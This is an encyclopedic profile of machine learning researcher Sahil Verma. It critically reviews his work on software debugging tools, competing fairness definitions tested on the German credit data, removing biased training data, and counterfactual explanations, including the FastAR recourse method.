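# Sahil Verma: research on fairness, counterfactual explanations and AI safety

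## Education, research posts and collaborators

Sahil Verma earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of Washington in Seattle. He does research in machine learning, in which programs learn from example data instead of following hand-written rules. His two best-known papers are surveys. "Fairness Definitions Explained", from his undergraduate years, compares rival mathematical definitions of a fair decision. A later review covers counterfactual explanations, which describe how changing an input would have changed a model's decision. His spring 2024 CV lists more than 1,100 citations for the fairness paper and more than 500 for the review. Since 2023 most of his papers have been about the robustness and safety of large models.

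Three terms recur throughout this work. A classifier is a model that assigns each case to a category, such as good or bad credit, after training on cases whose categories are known. A black-box model is one whose outputs a researcher can see but whose inner workings they do not use. Robustness is a model's ability to keep behaving correctly when its inputs or training data are unusual or have been tampered with.

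Several researchers share Verma's name. The computer science bibliography dblp lists him as *Sahil Verma 0003*, while "Sahil Verma 0001" works at Amazon, where this Verma was once an intern. The list for *Verma, Sahil* in ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, includes one paper on predicting shipping costs and another on predicting events. Both are probably by the Verma who works at Amazon, because neither appears in this Verma's dblp record and both have a co-author, Abhishek Persad, who is on none of this Verma's papers.

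### Undergraduate research on software

Verma studied electrical engineering, with a minor in computer science, at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur (IIT Kanpur) from July 2015 to July 2019. He worked there with his adviser, Subhajit Roy, on program repair, which uses software to find faults in other programs and propose corrections. Their first paper together, "Synergistic debug-repair of heap manipulations", appeared at the software engineering conference ESEC/FSE in 2017. The heap is the region of memory where a running program creates and changes structures such as linked lists. Faults there are hard to trace because one wrong link can corrupt a structure long before the program visibly fails. A longer version of the paper, "Debug-localize-repair", appeared in the journal *Formal Methods in System Design* in 2021.

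Verma's summer internships in those years were close to this kind of work. At the National University of Singapore, from May to August 2017, he wrote a tool that turns constraint satisfaction problems into C programs. Solving such a problem means finding values that meet many conditions at once, as in a sudoku. The subject matches that of a 2019 paper he wrote with Roland Yap on testing symbolic execution, a technique that treats a program's inputs as unknowns and solves for the values that lead down each path through the code. Constraint problems written as C programs are good tests for symbolic execution tools, which must in effect solve the problem to find an input that meets all the program's conditions. The next summer, at the computer science laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he worked on automating the choice of how many bits a program uses for each decimal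 number. Using fewer bits saves time and memory but reduces precision. His dblp record lists no paper on that subject.

### The fairness paper and the question of a Vancouver post

Verma's first machine learning paper also came from software engineering. *Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018) appeared at a workshop on software fairness at the International Conference on Software Engineering. Julia Rubin is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver and studies the quality, security and reliability of software and AI systems.

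Whether Verma ever held a post at UBC is uncertain. The paper places Verma at IIT Kanpur and only Rubin at UBC, and Verma and Rubin's slides for the workshop talk of 29 May 2018 have the same two affiliations. Against this, Stackforce's *Sahil Verma*, a third-party career profile, includes a UBC internship on fairness in machine learning from May to August 2017. Those are exactly the months of the Singapore internship. Verma left UBC off both his CV and his website, though Singapore, MIT and ETH Zurich are on both. (The CV is not flawless either: the fairness workshop is under 2017 there, a year early.)

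Verma may have worked for Rubin remotely during the Singapore summer or split the summer between the two cities, but neither is confirmed. The project continued after that summer, since the paper's citation counts date from January 2018, when he was a student in Kanpur. It is safest to say that he collaborated with a UBC professor while at IIT Kanpur.

### ShapeFlow

Verma was an intern at ETH Zurich from June to September 2019, between his Kanpur degree and his doctorate, and worked there on errors in machine learning code. This work produced ShapeFlow, a tool that applies the methods of his earlier software research to programs written with TensorFlow, Google's library for building neural networks.

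TensorFlow programs operate on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. A tensor's shape is the list of its lengths along each dimension, and every operation requires compatible shapes. A 3-by-6 matrix can multiply a 6-by-4 matrix, but not a 4-by-3 one. Shape mistakes are common and can waste a lot of time, since a program may load a large dataset and train for a long time before it reaches the faulty line.

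Verma and Su (2020), in *ShapeFlow*, proposed running the program without the numbers. They replaced TensorFlow's functions with versions that have the same names but take in only a shape and give back only a shape. Max-pooling is a simple case. TensorFlow's own function slides a small window across an image and keeps the largest value at each stop. ShapeFlow's version only needs to know how big the result will be, which along each side is

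(n − k) / s + 1

where n is the length of the side, k the width of the window and s the size of each step. A 28-by-28 image with a window of 2 and a step of 2 becomes 14 by 14, and ShapeFlow passes that on to the next operation. Functions that leave the shape alone return it at once. ShapeFlow also omits the backward pass, the stage of training in which TensorFlow works out how to adjust the model. When two shapes clash, the program stops with an error message much like TensorFlow's own.

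ShapeFlow does not require the programmer to change or annotate anything. Ariadne, an earlier tool, analyses the code without running it. In its developers' introductory example, the programmer would have to write the expected shape beside 16 of 36 lines. Verma and Su's example is a program for recognising handwritten digits in which the programmer has swapped the images with their labels. With 100 rounds of training before the faulty line, TensorFlow took 43 seconds to reach the error and ShapeFlow took 4.2 seconds.

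In a wider test, Verma and Su ran ShapeFlow on 52 programs, some faulty and some corrected, from two existing collections of bugs. It raised no false alarms and missed one fault. That miss is debatable, because TensorFlow reported an error about misuse of a function, not a shape mismatch. On 14 faulty programs that the developers of rival tools had also used, ShapeFlow caught 13, Pythia 11 and Ariadne none.

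Verma and Su reported that ShapeFlow was on average 499 times as fast as TensorFlow when both ran on full datasets. One program, which ran 23,532 times as fast, accounts for nearly all of that average. Without it the mean falls to about 38, and the median across all the timed programs is 10. Developers usually try out new code on a few data points first, and in that setting ShapeFlow was on average 24 times as fast. Very small programs gained almost no speed. Verma and Su converted only the 118 TensorFlow functions that their test programs needed, so the accuracy result doesn't show how well ShapeFlow would work on programs that call other functions. dblp lists the paper only as a preprint.

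### The Washington doctorate and Arthur AI

Verma started at the University of Washington in September 2019 with a fellowship from its Allen School of Computer Science and Engineering. His two advisers, Jeff Bilmes and Chirag Shah, came from different fields. Bilmes is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the university and founded its MELODI laboratory for machine learning and optimisation. Shah belongs to the Information School as well as to computer science and human-centred design, according to the university's *AI Area of Research Impact*. Verma's 2020 paper with Ruoyuan Gao on fairness in search and recommendation is the first to show Shah's influence.

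Verma moved gradually from software to machine learning. In a 2021 preprint with Michael Ernst and René Just, both software engineering researchers at Washington, Verma proposed a way to find and remove biased training data while treating the model as a black box. The method resembles debugging, applied to data instead of code. Verma was also a teaching assistant in both subjects, for introductory machine learning in 2021 and introductory software engineering in 2023.

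From June 2020 to September 2021, while working on his doctorate, Verma held a research fellowship at Arthur AI, a company that sells tools for monitoring machine learning models. He worked there with Keegan Hines and with John Dickerson, who was also a professor at the University of Maryland. Neither Verma's CV nor his website lists a post at Maryland, though the university sometimes appears next to his name because of Dickerson's affiliation.

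Verma wrote the review of counterfactual explanations with Hines and Dickerson. It won the best paper award and a graphics card from Nvidia at a NeurIPS workshop in 2020. Shah, Varich Boonsanong and Minh Hoang had joined as authors by the time it appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2024. Verma, Hines and Dickerson also developed FastAR, which generates such explanations as a series of steps. They presented it at the AAAI conference in 2022 and filed a US patent application for it. In 2021, Verma and Dickerson wrote a short paper with Aditya Lahiri and Su-In Lee on the pitfalls of explainable machine learning in industry.

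### Later internships and the work with Bilmes's group

Verma was an intern at Amazon from June to October 2022, working on explanations for recommender systems, the software that picks which products or videos a person sees. A paper on that subject, written with Shah, Dickerson and three others, won a best student paper award at another NeurIPS workshop that year. In 2023 Verma, Shah, Dickerson and two colleagues studied what creators could change to get a better placement in such systems' recommendations. Stackforce also lists a second Amazon internship, in the summer of 2023, on language models that receive conflicting information. Verma's CV, which dates from after that summer, does not include it.

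From 2023 Verma worked more with Bilmes's group, and two of its members, Gantavya Bhatt and Arnav Das, became regular co-authors. They worked with Verma, Shah and Dickerson on the paper about removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants through the training data. The paper won the best oral presentation award at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023. Bhatt and Das also worked with Verma, Hannaneh Hajishirzi, Yanai Elazar and others on a study of how many pictures of a subject an image generator must train on before it can imitate that subject.

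Verma had a smaller part in *COBRA* (2024), as fourth of five authors, after Das, Bhatt and Lilly Kumari and before Bilmes. The paper, which the group presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, deals with few-shot adaptation, which means fitting a model to a new task from only a handful of labelled examples. One remedy is to retrieve extra examples from a large pool. The usual method retrieves those most similar to the handful, but they may be near-copies of one another, so each extra image adds little.

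COBRA scores the whole set of fetched examples together, using measures known as combinatorial mutual information. These start from a function f that rates how much a set of images contains, with diminishing returns as similar images pile up. If A is the fetched set and Q the original handful, the score is

f(A) + f(Q) − f(A ∪ Q)

which is large when the two sets have a lot in common. The choice of f decides how much variety counts. Das and colleagues showed that fetching by similarity alone amounts to one choice of f, and that other choices yield sets that are relevant and also varied. The varied sets led to better results on several visual tasks.

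Hines and Verma worked together again on *OMNIGUARD* (2025), a method for detecting harmful prompts to large models. By then Hines was at Microsoft, as were co-authors Charlotte Siska and Chandan Singh, while Verma was still affiliated with Washington. Stackforce links the paper to a research internship at Microsoft in Redmond that began in July 2024. This is plausible, since the paper has Microsoft co-authors and Verma's CV lists him as available for an internship from June to October 2024. However, the only companies mentioned on his website are Amazon and Arthur AI.

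The university library posted Verma's thesis, *Towards Interpretable and Robust ML Systems* (2025), on 5 February 2026. His website still lists him as a PhD student, but the newest paper on it is from 2024. His most recent paper, again with Das, Bhatt and Bilmes, is about choosing training data to suit a particular task and appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. No reliable public source names a post he has held since the doctorate.

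## Definitions of fairness and the German credit example

In "Fairness Definitions Explained", Verma and Rubin tested one classifier for gender bias under 20 definitions of fairness that other researchers had proposed. They wanted to show why the same model can count as fair under some definitions and unfair under others.

Verma and Rubin used the German credit dataset, a public set of 1,000 loan records that is popular in fairness research. Each record has 20 attributes, such as the loan amount and the borrower's savings and job, plus a label of good or bad credit. Their classifier was a logistic regression, which gives each attribute a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability of good credit. They trained it on 90% of the records and tested it on the other 10%, repeating this ten times with a different tenth held out. They deliberately included gender among the model's inputs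 and treated it as the protected attribute, meaning a characteristic on which decisions should not discriminate. The dataset combines gender and marital status in one attribute and appeared to contain no single women, so they compared married and divorced men with married and divorced women.

### Three families of definition

Thirteen of the 20 definitions are statistical, meaning that they compare rates between groups. Let G be an applicant's gender, Y the credit status in the records and d the classifier's prediction, with 1 for good credit and 0 for bad. *Statistical parity* requires the classifier to predict good credit for the same share of each group:

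P(d = 1 | G = m) = P(d = 1 | G = f)

*Predictive parity* concerns only the applicants with a good prediction. The same share of them must really have good credit in each group. That share is the classifier's precision, or positive predictive value (PPV):

P(Y = 1 | d = 1, G = m) = P(Y = 1 | d = 1, G = f)

*Equal opportunity* concerns the applicants who really have good credit. The share of them that the classifier recognises, known as the true positive rate (TPR), must be the same in each group:

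P(d = 1 | Y = 1, G = m) = P(d = 1 | Y = 1, G = f)

*Equalized odds* adds the same condition for applicants with bad credit. The share of them who wrongly get a good prediction, the false positive rate (FPR), must also match:

P(d = 1 | Y = i, G = m) = P(d = 1 | Y = i, G = f), for i = 0 and i = 1

Verma and Rubin's figures for these four definitions were as follows.

| Measure | Men | Women | Verdict |
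|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted good credit | 0.81 | 0.75 | Fails statistical parity |
| Precision | 0.73 | 0.74 | Satisfies predictive parity |
| True positive rate | 0.86 | 0.86 | Satisfies equal opportunity |
| False positive rate | 0.70 | 0.55 | Fails equalized odds |

The classifier was therefore more likely to predict good credit for men with bad credit than for women with bad credit. But of the applicants it predicted to have bad credit, 51% of the men actually had good credit, compared with 37% of the women.

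Statistical definitions ignore everything about a person except the protected attribute. A bank could pick men at random and women by their savings and still satisfy statistical parity. The three similarity-based definitions compare individuals instead. One of them, which has the confusing name *causal discrimination*, requires the same prediction for any two people who differ only in gender. Verma and Rubin made an opposite-gender copy of each test applicant and found that the prediction changed for 8.8% of them. *Fairness through unawareness* only requires that the model not use gender. *Fairness through awareness* requires similar people to get similar results:

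D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ k(x, y)

Here k is the distance between applicants x and y, and D is the distance between the model's outputs for them. Somebody has to choose k, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Verma and Rubin tried a distance based on age. The model never broke the rule when the age gap was five years, but broke it for 6.7% of applicants when the gap was 25 years.

The four causal definitions need a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes influence which others. Verma and Rubin drew a small one as an illustration, in which gender influences the length of a person's employment and the amount they borrow. *Counterfactual fairness*, as they present it, forbids the prediction to depend on anything that gender influences, so a model that uses employment length violates it. The other three causal definitions allow some routes from gender to the decision and forbid others. For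 instance, one might accept that men and women get different results because they ask for different amounts. Verma and Rubin considered it impossible to test an existing classifier against causal definitions, so they gave no verdict on these four. (The counterfactual explanations that Verma worked on later are something else.)

In total, the classifier satisfied six definitions, partly satisfied two, failed eight and was not tested on four. Both partial results were for calibration, which requires that applicants with the same predicted probability turn out to have good credit equally often in each group. This was roughly true at high probabilities but not at low ones.

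### Why the definitions conflict

Much of this disagreement is unavoidable, because the two groups have different base rates. A base rate, p, is the share of a group that truly has good credit. In a group of N applicants, pN have good credit and the classifier recognises TPR × pN of them. These correct predictions are a fraction PPV of all its good predictions, so the number of wrong ones is TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N applicants with bad credit gives the false positive rate:

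FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If two groups have equal precision and equal true positive rates but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, except in extreme cases such as a classifier that never wrongly predicts good credit. Verma and Rubin credit the underlying result to Alexandra Chouldechova.

Their figures imply base rates of about 0.69 for men and 0.65 for women. With these base rates, the formula reproduces the reported false positive rates of roughly 0.70 and 0.55. The small difference in precision explains little of that gap, because the rates would still be about 0.68 and 0.56 if precision were 0.735 for both groups. A lender who wanted to equalise the false positive rates would have to give up equal precision or equal true positive rates.

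In their talk slides, Verma and Rubin give the base rates of good credit as 72% for men and 65% for women. The 72% seems to cover all the men in the dataset, including the single men whom their paper leaves out. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) reports 191 defaults among 690 men and 109 among 310 women, which means 72% of the men and 65% of the women had good credit.

The same conflict was behind a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether offenders will commit further crimes. *The Fairness Field Guide*, a review that connects fairness metrics with philosophy and law, recounts how the news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS's false positive rates differed between groups. Other researchers answered, also correctly, that it satisfied predictive parity.

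Verma and Rubin similarly concluded that whether their own classifier is fair depends on which definition one adopts. They called for more work on which definition suits which situation.

### How far to trust the tally

Some of the verdicts in the table of ticks and crosses are less certain than they look. Verma and Rubin gave no margins of error and set no threshold for how large a difference counts as a failure. They treated the difference between overall accuracies of 0.68 and 0.71 as minor, but failed the classifier on statistical parity, where the values were 0.75 and 0.81.

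Common practice is more tolerant. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, describe a widely used standard that allows a difference of up to 10% between groups, and a legal benchmark that requires the lower acceptance rate to be at least 80% of the higher. Verma and Rubin's classifier would meet both for statistical parity, since the women's acceptance rate of 0.75 is 0.06 below the men's 0.81, or 93% of it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that a difference and a ratio can give different impressions. The gap also looks much larger as a ratio of rejection rates, since the men's 0.19 is only 76% of the women's 0.25.

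The figures for *treatment equality*, which requires the ratio of false negatives to false positives to be the same for both groups, don't fit the rest. Verma and Rubin reported ratios of 0.56 for men and 0.62 for women, and judged that the classifier failed. Recalculating from their other rates gives about 0.44 and 0.46. The averaging may explain this, since the average of ten ratios usually differs from the ratio of two averages. The recalculated gap of 0.02 is smaller than some that they called minor, so the classifier would arguably pass on these figures.

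The test of fairness through unawareness has a more serious problem. Verma and Rubin retrained the classifier without gender, changed each test applicant's gender and found that no prediction changed. They took this as evidence that no other attribute was acting as a proxy for gender. But a model that never receives gender can't respond to a change in it, so the result was certain in advance. If employment length predicted gender fairly well, with women tending to have shorter employment, the model could disadvantage women by penalising short employment and still pass, because the test changes only gender. A better check would measure how well the other attributes predict gender.

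Verma, Ernst and Just corrected this in a later paper, *Removing biased data to improve fairness and accuracy* (2021). They note that a model without the sensitive attribute scores perfectly on such a test simply because of how the test defines similar people. They also warn that a model can use proxies, such as a postcode that indicates race.

The 8.8% figure for causal discrimination is hard to interpret too. The dataset has separate categories for married and divorced men but only one for married and divorced women, so it is unclear which category a woman's male copy should be in. The classifier's weights were −0.04 for married men, −0.08 for the women and −0.14 for divorced men, so the copy would do slightly better than the woman if he were married and slightly worse if he were divorced. Verma and Rubin don't say which category they used.

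### The error in the German credit data

The largest problem came to light after the paper appeared, when the statistician Ulrike Grömping published a correction of the dataset in 2019. The original documentation contained serious errors. According to the corrected version, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), nobody can recover an applicant's sex from the data, because women who are or have been married share a code with single men. The old documentation assigned that code to women alone.

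The group that Verma and Rubin compared with men included single men as well as women. Their example applicant Alice, whom they describe as a 22-year-old married woman, may have been a single man. The records labelled as single men, which they set aside, must belong to other people, since the real single men are in the group with the women. The absence of single women from the 1,000 records was probably a sign of the labelling error.

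The correction also changes what the base rates mean. The loans date from 1973 to 1975, not from 1994 as the slides state, and the sample has a much higher proportion of bad loans than the bank had. It also leaves out everyone the bank turned down. The base rates of 0.69 and 0.65 are therefore weak evidence about the bank's applicants, and even weaker evidence about men and women in general.

Verma and Rubin could not have known this in 2018. Their explanation of the conflict still holds, because the algebra works for any two groups with different base rates. But their results no longer support any finding about gender bias in German lending.

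Many researchers kept using the faulty variable after the correction, including Verma in his 2021 paper. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), Fabris, Messina and colleagues found that German credit was the third most used dataset in the 558 fairness articles they surveyed. They advised readers to treat experiments that extract sex from it as "noisy at best". Luo and colleagues still extracted gender from the dataset in 2025, as did *First-See-Then-Design* (2026), a paper on trade-offs between performance and fairness.

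### Choosing a definition

Verma and Rubin treated the choice of definition mainly as an open research question. They planned to study reported cases of software discrimination and identify the notion of fairness behind each. In *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics*, a tutorial from the same year, Arvind Narayanan (2018) argued instead that the definitions carry values and politics, and that technical considerations cannot settle moral debates. On this view, it is good that there are many definitions, and looking for the one true definition is a mistake.

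The two positions are partly compatible. Research can establish which definitions conflict and what trade-offs each involves, as the formula above does, but it cannot settle whether wrongly refusing a good applicant is worse than treating men and women with bad credit differently. Recent reviews have not resolved this. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) concludes that the right metric depends on the context and that finding a single universal definition remains a major challenge.

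If the choice is about values, one option is to ask the people the decisions affect. Luo and colleagues did this with people who had no AI expertise, using a credit-rating model trained on the German data. Their analysis covers 26 participants, who chose which attributes to protect, which definition to apply to each and how much unfairness to accept. None chose statistical parity, one of the most common definitions in research. Twenty used different definitions for different attributes, and 15 wanted to protect whether the applicant had a telephone, an attribute experts rarely consider. For the most common pairings of attribute and definition, participants accepted between about 3% and 6% unfairness on average, well below the usual 10% or 20%.

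Participants most often chose counterfactual fairness, which Luo and colleagues defined as getting the same result when one attribute changes and all the others stay fixed. The name is misleading, because Verma and Rubin call this test causal discrimination. The test ignores proxies for the attribute, so the study is not evidence of public support for the causal definition of counterfactual fairness.

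People may also not fully understand the fairness rules they are choosing. For *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020), Saha, Schumann, John Dickerson (later Verma's co-author) and colleagues explained one of several fairness rules for hiring to each of 349 people and then tested them on it. Those who understood their rule least tended to object to it less, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that people agree with a rule.

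### Removing biased training data

In the 2021 paper, Verma, Ernst and Just moved from measuring unfairness to reducing it. Their main measure was individual discrimination, the share of pairs of similar people who get different predictions. They reasoned that some past decisions in the training data are more biased than others, and that deleting the most biased ones should give a fairer model.

The method starts by generating random people and giving each a copy with a different value of the sensitive attribute, such as race. It then selects the pairs where the model's predictions differ. In each pair, it treats the less confident prediction as the wrong one. A technique called influence functions then estimates how much each training record contributed to these errors. The method deletes the most influential records, 1% of the data at a time, and retrains the model until discrimination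 stops falling.

Verma and colleagues illustrate this with seven invented loan decisions, one of which refuses a loan to a Black applicant with a high income. A model trained on all seven treated 181 of 700 pairs differently. After the method deleted that decision, a model trained on the remaining six treated only one pair differently. Deleting the next record on the list as well raised discrimination to 16%, so the method would stop after the first deletion.

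They then ran eight experiments on six real datasets covering incomes, German credit, student grades, reoffending, credit card defaults and salaries. In each experiment they trained 240 neural networks with different settings. For the least discriminatory network in each, average discrimination fell from 4.7% to zero and average accuracy rose from 81% to 87%. The average gap in statistical parity fell from 21 percentage points to 13.

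These results are less impressive when compared with simply leaving out the sensitive attribute, which also gave zero discrimination, by construction, with 85% accuracy and the same 13-point gap. The new method had a clearer advantage in a second set of experiments, where similar people could also differ by up to 10% in numerical attributes such as age. It reached 0.65% discrimination and 91% accuracy there, compared with 1.2% and 80% for leaving the attribute out.

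The accuracy figures need caution because Verma and colleagues measured accuracy on test data after removing the records their own method flagged as unfair. They argue that a good model should match fair decisions, not biased ones. This is reasonable if the flagged records are unfair, but the experiments don't independently establish that they are. A model trained without such records is also likely to do better on a test without them.

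Verma and colleagues also say that theirs was the only one of eight techniques that always improved accuracy, individual discrimination and statistical parity together. Their own figures do not support this. Leaving out the sensitive attribute also improved all three on average, and the new method did not improve all three on every dataset. The gap in statistical parity grew for three of the eight least discriminatory networks in the first set of experiments. On German credit it rose from 1.6 to 9.8 points, though the coding error makes that result hard to interpret.

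Other researchers have since developed the idea of improving fairness by deleting training data. *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) selects influential records in a similar way but avoids retraining the model. It aims to improve statistical parity and equal opportunity instead of reducing individual discrimination.

Verma also studied fairness in systems that rank items instead of making yes-or-no decisions. His short 2020 paper with Ruoyuan Gao and Chirag Shah, "Facets of Fairness in Search and Recommendation", compares ways of defining fairness for these systems. An item can lose out in a ranking without being rejected, because few people look far down the list.

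## Counterfactual explanations and algorithmic recourse

While the fairness tests in Verma's early papers assess a model across many people, a counterfactual explanation concerns one decision about one person. For example, a lender might tell a refused applicant that the model would have approved the loan if their income had been $2,000 higher. Algorithmic recourse is narrower because it covers only changes that a person can make to get a better decision. Telling applicants that they would have got the loan if they were ten years younger is a counterfactual explanation, but it gives them no recourse. Researchers often use the two terms interchangeably.

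Counterfactual explanations differ from several similar-sounding ideas. Feature importance scores show which inputs influenced a decision most, but not what change would reverse it. A counterfactual shows such a change but doesn't identify the main reason for the refusal. Adversarial examples come from almost the same calculation, a search for a small change that flips a model's answer. They are meant to fool the model, so a change to an image, for instance, should be too slight to notice. Counterfactual fairness is a property of a model rather than advice to the person affected by a decision.

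### From the nearest change to a feasible one

Let x be the applicant's details, f the model and y′ the decision the applicant wants. The basic method looks for the new details x′ that solve

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

where d measures the size of the change. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the first algorithm of this kind in 2017. A common choice of d adds up the changes in all the features, after dividing each by how much that feature usually varies, so that dollars and years are comparable.

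Later researchers added other requirements. Actionability excludes changes that a person can't make. People can't change their birthplace, and they can change their credit score only indirectly, such as through income or borrowing. Sparsity means changing few features (at most two, in one proposal), because short explanations are easier to follow. Closeness to real data excludes profiles that hardly anyone has, such as the highest level of education in the youngest age group. Causal consistency requires features to change together as they do in life, so anyone who gains a degree must also get older.

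An invented lending rule shows why the nearest change may be poor advice. Suppose a lender approves everyone for whom

I + 4T ≥ 60

where I is annual income in thousands of dollars and T is years in the current job. An applicant with an income of $44,000 and two years in the job scores 52, so the lender refuses. Suppose also that income typically varies by $20,000 between applicants and time in a job by four years. Earning $8,000 more would raise the score to 60, at a distance of 8/20 = 0.4. Staying in the job for two more years would also raise it to 60, at a distance of 2/4 = 0.5.

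The higher income is therefore the nearest counterfactual. But if the applicant can get that rise only by changing employer, T falls to zero and the score is 52 again, so waiting two years is better advice even though the formula ranks it second.

### The review of 2020 and 2024

Verma, Dickerson and Hines compared the available methods against these demands in the 2020 version of their review. They collected 39 papers, scored the algorithms from 29 of them on a common rubric and discussed the other ten separately. Ten of the 29 algorithms considered which features a person can change, 11 kept their suggestions close to real data and three considered causal relations. Only one could handle new applicants without solving a new optimisation problem for each, and it needed access to the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input.

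None of the 39 papers included a user study. Researchers instead used measures such as distance and the number of features changed to estimate how easily a person could act on the advice. The loan example shows how such a measure can mislead. Verma and colleagues listed user studies among 15 challenges for future research. They also called for advice to be given as a series of steps, for services that update the advice when an applicant returns, and for methods that work when the causal relations are only partly known. Another challenge was to tell applicants what must not change. Their example was someone who moves to a better-paid job and loses out because the model also rewards long employment.

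The review cites an experiment in which the difficulty of reaching the suggested profile differed significantly between men and women. A lender could therefore satisfy some of the group definitions of fairness and still give one group advice that is harder to follow.

*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (Verma, Boonsanong and colleagues, 2024) is a 42-page expansion of the 2020 review, whose title did not mention recourse.

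Other researchers have since raised problems that the 2020 rubric did not include. One is privacy, because a counterfactual can reveal information about real people. Vo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations*, generated counterfactuals from German credit data and compared them with another version of the same dataset. With DiCE-Random, a method that tries random changes, 24% of the counterfactuals matched a single record exactly, compared with 0.2% for their own method, L2C, which groups numerical values into ranges.

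### FastAR: recourse as a series of steps

Verma, Hines and Dickerson (2021) responded to the review's call for step-by-step advice with FastAR, a method they presented in *Amortized Generation of Sequential Algorithmic Recourses for Black-box Models*. Their example is a 25-year-old cleaner who earns $20,000 and has a high-school education. Earlier methods would return only a final profile that the model approves. FastAR sets out a path in which the cleaner might spend three or four years on a bachelor's degree, with or without a part-time job, and then take a clerical post at $60,000 or a technical one at $80,000.

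FastAR treats recourse as a Markov decision process, a model of a series of choices in which each outcome depends only on the current state and the action taken. The state consists of all the applicant's feature values. In the experiments, each action changes one feature that the applicant can control. A transition function then computes the new state, blocking forbidden changes, such as getting younger, and adding side effects. In one small example, moving up a level of education has a 50% chance of also moving the person into the next age group.

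Each action a leads to a new state s′ and earns a reward, which amounts to

r = −c(a) − λD(s′) + b(s′)

Here c is the cost of the action, D is the distance from the new profile to the nearest record in the training data, and λ sets how heavily to penalise unrealistic profiles. The bonus b is 100 if the model approves the new profile. Otherwise it equals the model's estimated probability of approval, which rewards progress towards approval. FastAR needs only the model's outputs, so it works on black-box models, but this partial reward requires a probability as well as a yes or no.

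A program called an agent practises on this process by trial and error, starting from real training records. It learns a policy, which is a rule that gives the best next action for any state. For a new person, FastAR applies this policy step by step until the model approves the profile, without any new optimisation. "Amortized" in the title refers to spreading the computation of one training run over many applicants.

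Verma and colleagues also tried calculating the best action for every state exactly. With only nine of the 20 German credit features, this took 24 hours. Using all 20 would have produced about 142 billion states, even with each numerical feature reduced to four values.

### What the experiments showed

Verma and colleagues tested FastAR on German credit, Adult Income (a US census dataset for predicting high earners) and a dataset of credit card defaults. For each dataset they trained a small neural network, then sought recourse for the people with an unfavourable prediction: 257 in the German data, 7,229 in Adult Income and 5,363 in the credit card data. The coding error in the German data matters less here than it did for the fairness results, because they were comparing methods and drew no conclusions about men and women.

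They compared FastAR with nine other methods, three of which are shown in the table. The greedy method takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. MACE uses a mathematical solver with full access to the model and was too slow for the two larger datasets.

| Dataset and method | Success rate | Features changed | Distance from real data | Causal and fixed-feature rules respected | Seconds per person |
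|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit: FastAR | 97.3% | 1.22 | 0.72 | 100% | 0.07 |
| German credit: greedy | 49.8% | 1.81 | 0.48 | 100% | 4.59 |
| German credit: DiCE-Random | 100% | 1.93 | 2.40 | 93.4% | 0.17 |
| German credit: MACE, on a logistic regression | 100% | 1.99 | 0.60 | 97.1% | 38.45 |
| Adult Income: FastAR | 100% | 1.00 | 0.18 | 100% | 0.015 |
| Adult Income: greedy | 97.7% | 1.18 | 0.17 | 95.0% | 0.27 |
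| Adult Income: DiCE-Random | 100% | 1.64 | 1.24 | 90.0% | 0.22 |
| Credit Default: FastAR | 99.9% | 1.01 | 0.32 | 100% | 0.051 |
| Credit Default: greedy | 65.1% | 1.25 | 0.22 | 99.9% | 4.67 |
| Credit Default: DiCE-Random | 100% | 2.33 | 3.09 | 97.7% | 0.39 |

FastAR had the best combination of high success rate, few changes and fast answers among the methods compared. Its perfect score for following the rules is less impressive, because its transition function contains them and most of the other methods received only part of that information. When Verma and colleagues gave realism more weight by raising λ from 0.1 to 10, FastAR's success rate fell to 41% on German credit and 47% on Credit Default, but stayed at 100% on Adult Income.

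The results provide little evidence about long plans like the cleaner's. On Adult Income, FastAR changed an average of 1.00 features. In that experiment, more education also raises a person's age, so advice to study would have changed at least two features, and FastAR therefore almost never gave it. FastAR may have changed the same feature over several steps, but the experiment barely tested sequences that combine different kinds of action.

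Verma and colleagues cite a user study by Ronal Singh and others, in which 54 participants each considered 15 scenarios and on the whole preferred step-by-step advice to a single end point. The study supports giving advice in steps, but it doesn't show that people could carry out FastAR's plans, and Verma and colleagues did not run a user study of their own.

The times in the table exclude training, which took about two hours for German credit and one hour for each of the others. A version built on distributed software needed only 15 to 20 minutes. On German credit, FastAR was a tenth of a second faster per person than DiCE-Random, so a two-hour training run would save computing time overall only after about 72,000 applicants. Compared with MACE, it would do so after about 190. Speed is a good reason to choose FastAR for a large lender or when the alternative is a slow solver, but the quality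 of the advice is a better reason for a small lender.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanations*, a post on Arthur AI's website, Verma, Hines and Dickerson recommended the method, then called FastCFE, for "real-world and high-volume use cases". The US patent application is consistent with that commercial aim.

### A less favourable comparison

Vo and colleagues later tested FastAR on a different task. They wanted to give each person 100 varied counterfactuals to choose from, and to explain favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones. A trained FastAR agent aims for only one outcome, so they had to train separate models for favourable and unfavourable outcomes. It also looks for a single best path, so they trained 100 versions from different starting points and pooled the answers.

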